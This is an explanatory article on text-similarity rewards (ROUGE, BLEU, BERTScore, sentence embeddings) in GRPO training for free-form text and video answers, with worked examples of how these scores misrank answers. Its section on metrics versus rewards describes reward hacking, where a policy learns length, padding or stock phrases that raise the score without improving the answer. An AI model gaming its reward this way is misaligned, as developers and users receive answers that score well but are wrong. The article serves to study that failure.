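# Text-similarity rewards in reinforcement learning for language and video answers, and how well they track human judgement

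## Why free-form answers are hard to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure gives it a numerical score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers apply this method to language models, and to models that answer questions about video, usually after the model has learned to write by imitating text. If the answer to a question is a number or a letter, a short program can compare it with a stored correct answer. This simple check doesn't work for free-form answers, which the model writes in its own words. One substitute that takes little computation is a similarity reward, which measures how closely the answer resembles a reference answer that a person or another model wrote beforehand. ROUGE and BLEU, the best-known scores of this kind, count the words and word sequences that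 two texts share. Other scores use a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the two lists are. Researchers built ROUGE and BLEU to grade summaries and translations, and they disagree about how well these scores work as training rewards.

### One question in two formats

Take a clip of a man in a kitchen and the question "What does the man do with the red cup?" In the clip he puts the cup in the sink. A multiple-choice version might offer four options: (A) he drinks from it, (B) he puts it in the sink, (C) he hands it to a woman, (D) he throws it away. The reward is 1 if the model names B and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes this kind of reward as

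$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if is\_equivalent}(a, o) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *a* is the stored answer and *o* the model's output. For letters and numbers a program can decide equivalence without trouble, and the field speaks of "verifiable" or checkable rewards.

Now remove the options and store the reference answer "He puts it in the sink". A model might produce any of these:

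- He puts it in the sink.
- The man sets the cup down in the sink.
- He puts it in the bin.
- He drinks from it.

The top two answers are right and the other two are wrong. Exact matching accepts only the word-for-word copy and gives the correct paraphrase zero, the same as the wrong answers. Counting shared words scores a wrong answer above the correct paraphrase. "He puts it in the bin" contains five of the reference's six words, while the paraphrase contains only three, and the one word that settles the question counts for just a sixth of the score.

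Answers are harder to reward when no single fact settles whether they are correct. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) worked with responses that average 185 words. The quality of these responses depends on coherence, fluency and informativeness, and the researchers note that discrete rules hardly capture any of these. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament-GRPO* that long-form writing often has no reliable reference answer.

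Developers have largely kept to questions with checkable answers. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used mostly multiple-choice or numerical training data so that the rewards would be reliable, and added a smaller share of free-form data for flexibility. But a model that guesses at random among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. Partly for this reason, *EVA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had its data generator write open-ended questions. The paper adds that it is hard to write a balanced set of options without giving away clues to the answer. Nine-tenths of the questions in its reinforcement learning stage were open-ended.

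### The training loop

The developer gives the model, called the policy, a question. The model samples each next word partly at random, so it can produce several different answers to the same question. The reward procedure scores each answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The process then repeats with new questions and the adjusted model.

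The studies above all use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An algorithm of this type needs a baseline, since a reward of 0.6 means little until one knows whether the model usually gets 0.2 or 0.9 on that question. The older standard method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO drops it and takes the average score of the sampled group as the baseline. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

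$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the mean of the group's rewards and *σ* their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a person grades the four red-cup answers 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (The standard deviation here divides by *G*, as in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which also adds a small constant to the advantage's denominator. Dividing by *G* − 1 instead gives ±0.87, which makes no substantive difference.) The table shows the person's grades and the two automatic scores, with the resulting advantage after each reward.

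| Sampled answer | Person's grade | Exact match | Share of reference words |
|---|---|---|---|
| He puts it in the sink. | 1 → +1.00 | 1 → +1.73 | 1.00 → +1.26 |
| The man sets the cup down in the sink. | 1 → +1.00 | 0 → −0.58 | 0.50 → −0.63 |
| He puts it in the bin. | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −0.58 | 0.83 → +0.63 |
| He drinks from it. | 0 → −1.00 | 0 → −0.58 | 0.33 → −1.26 |

If the reward counts shared words, this update makes the model more likely to answer that the cup went in the bin and less likely to give the correct paraphrase. The example is contrived, and ROUGE and BLEU are more refined than a raw word count, but it shows that GRPO makes an answer more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains that an advantage compares an answer only with others to the same question,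 and gives this as the reason GRPO often runs with many samples per question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, Zhang and colleagues 8, and Li and colleagues 4.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. The probability of the harmless words "He puts it in the" therefore rises or falls together with that of the word that made the answer right or wrong. A clipping rule limits how much the algorithm can gain by shifting a token's probability in one update. The standard objective also subtracts a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the model's word probabilities drift from those of a reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves out the penalty.

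### The same score as a metric and as a reward

When researchers report a ROUGE score, they compute it on a finished model's answers, and the score does not change the model. A good deal of error is tolerable in that use, particularly if it affects all the compared systems alike. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) reports that ROUGE correlates well with human judgement when ranking whole summarisation systems, but could hardly identify the summaries people liked among 2,500 individually rated ones. GRPO compares a handful of answers to a single question, all from one model, which is much closer to comparing individual summaries than to ranking systems.

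Training also repeats the comparison many times. If some habit, such as a stock phrase or a particular length, raises the score without improving the answer, a few samples will show that habit by chance. Those samples receive a positive advantage, so the habit becomes more common in the next round. This is reward hacking, an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. The KL penalty is the usual way to limit reward hacking because it keeps the model near its starting point, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a deserved reward from an undeserved one. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and that even PRM800K, a data set that trained annotators labelled carefully, has errors in roughly 20% of its labels.

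*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, treats overoptimisation as a special case of reward hacking. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators so that they could measure the true reward while training the policy against a proxy. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined.

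That result concerns learned reward models and may not carry over neatly to similarity rewards. With most similarity rewards, the reference answer itself earns the top score, so a model that could reproduce good references would be answering well. The problem is in ranking the imperfect answers that a model actually samples, where the wrong answer "He puts it in the bin" can outscore a correct paraphrase.

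### Two meanings of "weak"

A similarity reward can be weak because it correlates poorly with human preferences or because it gives similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse responses. These faults harm training in different ways. Li and colleagues attribute both to ROUGE and to BERTScore, which compares embeddings.

A score that measures the wrong thing produces advantages with the wrong sign, as in the bin example. If the error is systematic, more training compounds it, because each update pushes the model in the same wrong direction.

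In the extreme case, a score that hardly distinguishes answers gives every answer in a group the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to learning. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calls this a gradient stall. The paper resamples such groups in its runs with a fine-grained reward, but not in its comparison run with an all-or-nothing reward, so that the stall stays visible there. All-or-nothing rewards are prone to stalling because all eight samples may be wrong on a hard question. Similarity rewards are less prone to it because two differently worded answers seldom get exactly the same score.

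Near-ties are more harmful than ties. Take four rewards of 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29. Their standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The largest of these exceed the advantages produced above by the person's clear verdict of right and wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a gap of one hundredth, perhaps caused by a single synonym, can produce a full-sized update. If such gaps are unrelated to quality, they should largely cancel out over many questions, but learning will be slow and noisy. If they consistently favour something else, such as longer answers, the model learns that instead, and the reward is then weak in the other sense as well.

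### From translation scores to video answers

Researchers have trained text generators on text-similarity scores for more than a decade. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) addressed a mismatch between training and use. In training, a model predicted the next word of a reference text from the correct preceding words. In use, it had to continue from its own words, and researchers graded the whole output with BLEU or ROUGE. Ordinary training could not optimise those scores directly because they depend on word counts, which change in jumps and so are not differentiable. Reinforcement learning can, because it needs only the score and not its gradient. The paper's method, MIXER, was tested on translation, image captioning and summarisation. It started from a conventionally trained model, since training from random weights failed with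 a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. It applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each text at first, then extended it backwards to the whole text. A year later, *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) introduced a simpler baseline. It compared each sampled caption's score with that of the caption the model produces when it always takes the most probable word, and reinforced the samples that did better. GRPO uses a similar baseline, the group average, and *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) later applied GRPO to the same task. In both early papers, training on a score raised that score, sometimes at the expense of others.

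Researchers then turned to human preferences. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) called ROUGE a rough proxy for summary quality. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries and trained a reward model to predict which of two a person would choose. People preferred summaries optimised for this model to those optimised for ROUGE. Reward models became a standard tool, but they took a lot of resources, and in 2025 researchers returned to similarity scores. DeepSeek had shown with its R1 model that simple rule-based rewards could produce strong reasoning, and other groups applied the approach to questions whose answers no rule could check. Feng and colleagues used ROUGE for the free-form part of their video data. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang,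 Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether BLEU could replace the reward model altogether. They knew that earlier attempts with such rewards had led to unstable training and degraded text, but BLEU scored answers up to 48 times faster than the reward model they compared it with. That same year, Li and colleagues instead trained a small scoring model to do better than ROUGE-L and BERTScore. ROUGE has stayed in use, and in March 2026 Zhang and colleagues rewarded their video agent's open-ended answers with the average of three ROUGE scores.

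## Rewards that count shared words

Zhang and colleagues averaged three scores, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004, two years after BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) appeared. Both count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and compare those in the answer with those in the reference, regardless of what the words mean.

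### The ROUGE formulas

Suppose an n-gram *g* occurs *a*(*g*) times in the answer and *r*(*g*) times in the reference. The number of matches is

$$M_n = \sum_{g} \min\big(a(g),\, r(g)\big)$$

The minimum stops an answer from earning credit for a word more often than the reference contains it. If the answer has $N_A$ n-grams and the reference has $N_R$, then

$$P = \frac{M_n}{N_A}, \qquad R = \frac{M_n}{N_R}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2M_n}{N_A + N_R}$$

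Precision, *P*, is the share of the answer that matches the reference. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference that appears in the answer. F1 combines the two and equals twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the two lengths. ROUGE-1 applies these formulas to single words and ROUGE-2 to pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L replaces the number of matches with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

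People use the name ROUGE for different measures in this family. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L as recall alone and treats the F-measure as a variant, while Zhang and colleagues use F1. The "share of reference words" in the earlier example about the sink was ROUGE-1 recall. The choice matters a good deal in training because recall does not account for the answer's length.

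### Four answers about a red cup

Take the reference "the man puts the red cup on the table" and suppose the policy samples these four answers:

- A: "the man takes the red cup off the table" (false)
- B: "he sets the crimson mug down on the desk" (a fair paraphrase)
- C: "on the table" (true but incomplete)
- D: "he drinks from it" (false)

The reference, answer A and answer B each have nine words and eight pairs of adjacent words. Answer A shares seven words with the reference ("the" three times, then "man", "red", "cup" and "table"), so its ROUGE-1 is 14/18, or 0.78. It shares four pairs ("the man", "the red", "red cup" and "the table"), so its ROUGE-2 is 8/16, or 0.5. The seven shared words appear in the same order in both texts, so its ROUGE-L is also 0.78.

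The paraphrase shares only "on" and two instances of "the" with the reference, and its one matching word pair is "on the". C has only three words, but the reference contains all three and both of C's word pairs, so C scores 6/12 on ROUGE-1 and 4/10 on ROUGE-2, while D shares no words with the reference.

| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-1 | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L | Mean | Advantage |
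|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 7 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.69 | +1.31 |
| B (paraphrase) | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.13 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| C (fragment) | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | +0.45 |
| D (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.40 |

The mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.25. With this reward, GRPO most strongly reinforces the answer in which the cup leaves the table, and it makes the correct paraphrase less likely. If the policy also sampled a word-for-word copy of the reference, that copy would get the largest advantage (+1.50), but answer A would still get +0.59 and the paraphrase would fall to −0.64.

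### BLEU

BLEU is a precision score with a correction for short answers. For each *n* from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the number of matches, capped as in ROUGE, divided by the number of n-grams in the answer. Chang and colleagues, who used BLEU as a GRPO reward, give the standard formula:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

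Here *c* is the length of the answer and *r* is the length of the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally a quarter each, which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four precisions. The fragment "on the table" has perfect precision for every length of n-gram it contains, but the brevity penalty, *BP*, multiplies its score by exp(1 − 9/3), or about 0.14.

A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. This rarely mattered in translation research, where the program added up the counts over a whole test set and nearly always found a four-word match. But a reward has to score one answer at a time. None of the four red-cup answers shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so plain BLEU gives all of them zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

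Smoothing fixes this by replacing the zeros with small positive numbers. Chang and colleagues smooth their BLEU reward for this reason. One simple method adds 1 to every match count and every total, so A's precisions of 7/9, 4/8, 1/7 and 0/6 become 8/10, 5/9, 2/8 and 1/7. The table shows the counts before smoothing and the score after.

| Answer | Words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | Brevity penalty | Smoothed BLEU | Advantage |
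|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 7/9 | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1.00 | 0.35 | +1.59 |
| B (paraphrase) | 3/9 | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 1.00 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| C (fragment) | 3/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0/0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.58 |
| D (false) | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | −1.06 |

BLEU does slightly better than ROUGE here because its brevity penalty puts the fragment below the paraphrase, but the false answer still scores highest. Smoothing also gives D a score of 0.09, even though D shares no words with the reference. With very short answers, much of a smoothed score comes from the ones added to the counts rather than from the text.

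BLEU generally works poorly when reference answers are short. An exact copy of a three-word reference contains no four-word sequence, so unsmoothed BLEU is zero or undefined for a perfect answer. *TABQAWORLD* (2026), which tested models on questions about tables, found that ROUGE followed much the same pattern as accuracy while BLEU was far less consistent. The paper attributes this to BLEU's emphasis on exact n-gram precision, which is harsh when the reference answer is short.

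### Stems, synonyms and characters

Several variants loosen what counts as a match. Stemming strips word endings before the count, so "puts" matches "put" and "cups" matches "cup". Zhang and colleagues stem both texts. Stemming doesn't change the scores of the four answers above, since none of them differs from the reference only in an ending. It does raise the scores of answers in another tense, whether they are right or wrong. For example, it raises the mean ROUGE of "The man does not put the red cup on the table" from 0.76 to 0.86.

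METEOR, another translation score, looks for exact word matches, then matching stems, and finally synonyms, according to the survey *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022). A synonym list would probably include "crimson" for "red", but whether it includes "mug" for "cup" depends on who compiled it. Answer A would keep all seven of its matches either way.

Other variants compare characters instead of words. The best known is chrF, an F-score over short runs of characters. *Nsanku* (2026), a study of translation into Ghanaian languages, reports chrF alongside BLEU because chrF handles changing word forms better and does not require splitting text into words. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) relied on chrF almost entirely, since many of its languages pack several units of meaning into one long word, and a word-level score gives no credit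 for getting most of such a word right. The paper warns that the writing system affects the score. For example, Oromo spelling doubles many letters, which may inflate it.

Character-level scores have also been used in reinforcement learning. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on open-ended medical questions with a reward that combined a character-level ROUGE-L F1, a format check, a neural relevance score and an LLM judge's grade of the reasoning. At least in English, matching characters introduces its own errors. "Put" and "puts" sensibly get a character-level ROUGE-L of 0.86, but "takes" and "puts" get 0.44 because both contain a *t* followed later by an *s*, while "crimson" and "red" get only 0.20.

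### Wrong answers in the right words

Answer A differs from the reference in two words out of nine, and the formulas give "takes" no more weight than "the". Adding two words to negate the sentence reverses its meaning but leaves the score at 0.86, well above the score for A. ROUGE-1 does not change at all if two participants swap roles, so "The cat chases the dog" scores 1 against "the dog chases the cat". ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L partly account for word order and drop to 0.75 and 0.60, but the wrong statement still gets a mean of 0.78 across the three.

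*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a more natural example, a question about the purpose of the Apollo 11 mission. A factually wrong answer gets a high ROUGE score because it repeats phrases from the reference answer, including the names of the mission and the astronauts. A correct answer that uses "main goal" where the reference has "primary purpose" scores lower. Fluent models are good at producing wrong answers of this kind because they can guess most of the expected phrasing from the question.

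A paraphrased answer can score zero when the reference is short. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) cites a question about the sport in which Hope Solo played as a goalkeeper. The reference is "association football", and the answer "soccer" scores zero. In another of the paper's examples, the question is what Azkaban is a prison for, and the reference is "magical criminals". A model might reply "Wizards and witches who have committed crimes", and the paper reports a ROUGE-L of about 0.12 for that reply. This seems too high, as the two phrases share no words and the formula above gives zero. Mathematical answers have a similar problem, because 1/2 and 0.5 are equal but share no token. Chang and colleagues suspect that such variation is why BLEU did poorly on maths questions.

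The paraphrase B shares only the words "on" and "the" with the reference. Function words like these, also called stopwords, occur in nearly every English sentence. Adding a meaningless "the" to the front of B raises its mean ROUGE from 0.26 to 0.32, because the reference contains "the" three times and B contains it only twice.

*Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020) traced every matched word in ROUGE-1 to its grammatical role. Stopwords made up 54.6% of the score on TAC 2008, a standard set of news summaries, and 48.4% on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Matches that covered a verb together with its subject and object, roughly what is needed to state who did what, made up 0.3% and 1.5%.

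Those last figures are probably too pessimistic, since they require all three words to match exactly, and two texts can express the same fact in different words. But Deutsch and Roth also examined summaries in which experts had marked the phrases that carry the same information. On average, at most 25% of the ROUGE-1 score came from matches between those phrases. They conclude that ROUGE mostly measures whether two summaries are about the same topic. The proportions may differ for one-sentence answers, which leave less room for stray matches than summaries of several sentences. Some versions of ROUGE drop stopwords, but Deutsch and Roth note that researchers use them much less. In the red-cup group, a typical stopword list would remove "on" and "off", and with them half of the evidence that A is false.

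GRPO partly reduces this problem. If all the sampled answers contain the same function words, those words raise every score about equally, and their effect largely disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The remaining differences in score come from content words and may well be informative. But when the answers differ in phrasing, as in the group above, an answer scores higher for being phrased like the reference, whether or not it is true.

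### Length

Under recall-only ROUGE, appending text to an answer never lowers its score, because the reference length is fixed and the number of matches can only stay the same or rise. Suppose A continues: "the man takes the red cup off the table and puts it on the shelf". The answer is still false, but it now contains all nine words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 recall rises from 0.78 to 1. Training on this reward therefore encourages a policy to list as many possibilities as it can.

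F1 and BLEU penalise the extra words. The longer version of A has 15 words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 falls slightly, from 0.78 to 18/24, or 0.75. BLEU also falls because its precisions drop. The brevity penalty doesn't offset this, because it applies only to answers shorter than the reference. However, added text raises ROUGE-1 F1 whenever the share of its words that add new matches exceeds half the current F1. That threshold is 39% for an answer at 0.78. It is only 17%, or one new match in every six words, for the paraphrase at 0.33, so F1 discourages padding less when an answer has little overlap with the reference.

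The penalty can also lower the scores of answers that are long for good reasons. If the reference is the single word "sink", then "He puts it in the sink" has a ROUGE-1 of 2/7, or 0.29, even though it is correct and short. An answer of *n* words that contains the whole of an *m*-word reference can score no more than 2*m*/(*n* + *m*). A 100-word answer therefore cannot reach an F1 of 0.3 unless the reference has at least 18 words.

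*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this ceiling in hallucination detection, where researchers often label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3. Answers of more than 100 tokens from the model Mistral consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. In another test, the researchers repeated sentences within the model's answers without changing any facts. A copy of the reference written out twice has an F1 of 0.67, and five copies have 0.33, so repetition alone can cause a correct answer to be labelled wrong. After four repetitions, the apparent accuracy of detection on one data set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

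GRPO uses no such cut-off, so low scores do no harm as long as they are low for the whole group. The harm comes when answers in a group differ in length. If a group contains both "sink" and "He puts it in the sink", the one-word answer scores 1 and the sentence 0.29, so training favours the shorter answer although both are right. The effect is small when lengths are similar. *RECOM* (2026) compared models' answers to Reddit questions with people's replies of roughly the same length, and length typically accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a metric's scores.

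### Several references

One remedy for the paraphrase problem is to store several correct answers as references. If "he sets the mug down on the desk" is added to the red-cup example and each answer gets the higher of its two scores, the paraphrase shares eight words with its nearest reference. Its mean ROUGE rises from 0.26 to 0.89, and its advantage rises from −0.36 to +1.22, the highest in the group.

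The false answer still scores 0.69. If the program takes the best score over all references, a new reference can raise an answer's score but never lower it. A's advantage shrinks to +0.50 because the paraphrase has raised the average, but the update still makes the model more likely to claim that the man took the cup off the table. Extra references add more correct answers to match against, but they don't identify which differences from a reference make an answer wrong.

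The scores also combine references differently. BLEU takes each n-gram's maximum count over all the references and compares the answer's length with that of the reference closest in length. An answer can therefore get credit for one phrase from one reference and another phrase from a different one, even if the combination makes no sense. The ROUGE formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds up the matches with every reference and divides by the references' total length. With the two references above, a word-for-word copy of the original reference has a ROUGE-1 recall of 12/17, or 0.71. Under this rule, no natural answer can get a perfect score unless the references are nearly identical, and wording that the references share scores higher.

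Chang and colleagues had several language models write references, and BLEU agreed better with people's preferences as the number of references rose to five. Open questions can have far more than five good answers. *RECOM* scored each answer against the human reply that matched it best, over 11,528 Reddit posts. Even so, Mistral-7B's answers averaged about 23% on ROUGE-1 F1 and under 3% on four-gram BLEU. Reddit replies vary in quality, so a low score here does not mean the model's answer is bad. But on such questions a reward has to separate good answers from bad within a narrow range near the bottom of the scale.

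### Where overlap is a fair proxy

Counting shared words works well when an answer has essentially one correct wording. If a question asks for the text on a shop sign or the exact line a character speaks, a synonym is an error, and a missing or misplaced word should lower the reward. Much the same is true of names and technical terms. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* recommends ROUGE for questions whose stored answer contains several key terms that any good response must include. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds word-matching scores most useful when the output is short or has to follow the reference closely.

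A specific fact can produce a useful match even in longer answers. Chang and colleagues describe a prompt asking for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer that gave the correct figure, 6.1 billion, and a heading for each language had a BLEU score of 0.18, while the other answer scored 0.10, partly because the figure and headings matched the reference.

Word overlap can misjudge even short answers, since "soccer" and "association football" mean the same thing but share no words. *The Illusion of Progress* used trivia and search questions, whose reference answers are typically brief, and found that ROUGE misjudged many responses, partly because the models often gave long answers despite instructions to be concise. Adding five worked examples to the prompt to show the expected format generally narrowed the gap between results based on ROUGE and those based on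 an LLM judge. For one detection method applied to the model Llama, the gap shrank from 16.7% to 4.2%. The paper suggests that some of this improvement comes from matching the format rather than from better assessment of facts.

Developers who write their own training questions can choose ones whose answers suit word-overlap rewards. Zhang and colleagues prompted their data generator for concise answers, which leave less room for paraphrase than full descriptions. But concise answers also make each wrong word matter more. If the correct answer is "Neil Armstrong", then "Louis Armstrong" earns half the full ROUGE-1 score, and it receives a large positive advantage when every other answer in the group scores zero.

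## Rewards that compare embeddings

ROUGE and BLEU give no credit for "soccer" when the reference is "association football". A neural network trained on large amounts of text represents the two terms with similar vectors, called embeddings, because people use them in similar contexts. Some rewards compare a single embedding of each whole text, while BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens.

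### One vector per text

A sentence encoder first splits a text into tokens. A network such as BERT (Google, 2018) then computes a vector for each token based on the token and the words around it. Because texts differ in length, the encoder must combine a varying number of token vectors into one vector of fixed size. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) tried three ways of doing this and made averaging the token vectors its default.

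The paper also trained the network further so that sentences with similar meanings would have closer vectors. One version uses pairs of sentences, each with a target similarity, and adjusts the network so that each pair's score approaches its target. Another uses sets of three sentences and adjusts the network so that the first sentence's vector is closer to that of a related sentence than to that of an unrelated one.

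The usual score for two vectors *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries.

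Computing this reward takes one pass through a fairly small network for each sampled answer. A good encoder should rate "he sets the crimson mug down on the desk" as similar to "the man puts the red cup on the table", even though they share few words.

### BERTScore, token by token

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, left out the averaging step and compared the token vectors directly. The method computes the cosine between every token in the answer and every token in the reference, then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. If $x_i$ are the reference's token vectors and $\hat{x}_j$ the answer's, all scaled to length 1 so that their product is their cosine, then

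$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall averages each reference token's highest similarity to any answer token, and precision averages each answer token's highest similarity to any reference token. Both use the ROUGE-1 formulas, but with degrees of similarity instead of exact matches.

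In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". The paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" shares one word with the reference and has a ROUGE-1 of 0.25. The sentence "people like visiting places abroad", which means something else, shares two words and gets 0.44. BLEU and METEOR also wrongly score this sentence above the paraphrase. The table uses invented cosines to show how BERTScore would score the paraphrase.

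| Answer token | people | like | foreign | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consumers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| prefer | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| imported | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| cars | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

"Cars" matches itself at 0.95 rather than 1 because the words around it differ between the two sentences. The highest values in the columns average 0.875, which is the recall. The highest values in the rows are the same four numbers, so precision and F1 are also 0.875. If the five words of the other sentence have best matches of 0.95, 0.90, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.75, its precision is 0.71. If the reference's words have best matches of 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50 in that sentence, recall is 0.78 and F1 is 0.74, so the paraphrase now scores higher.

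BERTScore can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token is −log of the share of references that contain it. If "the" occurs in 900 of 1,000 references and "sink" in 3, then "sink" counts about 55 times as much as "the". This reduces the influence of function words, which inflate ROUGE-1. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that the weighting helped clearly with image captions but only slightly and inconsistently with translations, and they left it off by default.

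Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore sets no limit on how often a token can count as a match. An answer that writes the reference out twice gets a lower ROUGE-1 F1, but each of its tokens still has a near-perfect match, so its BERTScore should stay close to 1. BERTScore therefore does little to discourage repetition. It is also somewhat slower than BLEU, taking 15.6 seconds on a 2,998-sentence test set where BLEU took 5.4.

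### Small edits that change the meaning

Embeddings largely solve the paraphrase problem, but they help less with wrong answers that use the right words, such as answers that swap roles. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues tested this on PAWS, a data set with pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scores above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BLEU reached 0.53, ROUGE-L 0.54 and BERTScore about 0.69, which means BERTScore still scored the false pair higher in roughly three out of ten comparisons.

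Negation is harder still for many encoders. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about a polar bear study that might help fight obesity with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Most of the general-purpose encoders in the test failed to score the paraphrase much higher than the negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a 44-word sentence about grant funding produced a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the sentences raised the cosine to 0.98.

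This may be partly because an encoder that averages token vectors dilutes the effect of a single changed word in a long sentence. Opposites also tend to appear in the same contexts. For example, sentences about withholding a drug and administering it use much the same surrounding words, so a network that learns from context has limited information to tell the two verbs apart.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) generated different kinds of edits to test which ones cause errors in embedding models. Negation caused errors in about 29% of cases, and antonyms were also difficult. Replacing a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", caused errors in only about 9%. Models varied considerably, and many were moderately robust to negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise found that only some models could distinguish sentences with the same meaning from sentences with different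 meanings.

In the most detailed test, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses cosine thresholds to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One program was meant to flag rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original, which it defined as a cosine below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 edits that changed the meaning, and their lowest cosine was 0.83. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.96 against a version that began with "Administer". Cosine scores did worse on changed quantities and weakened obligations ("should" in place of "must") than on negation. For quantities, a faithful rewrite scored above an altered one in only 16% of comparisons on one set of texts and 7% on another.

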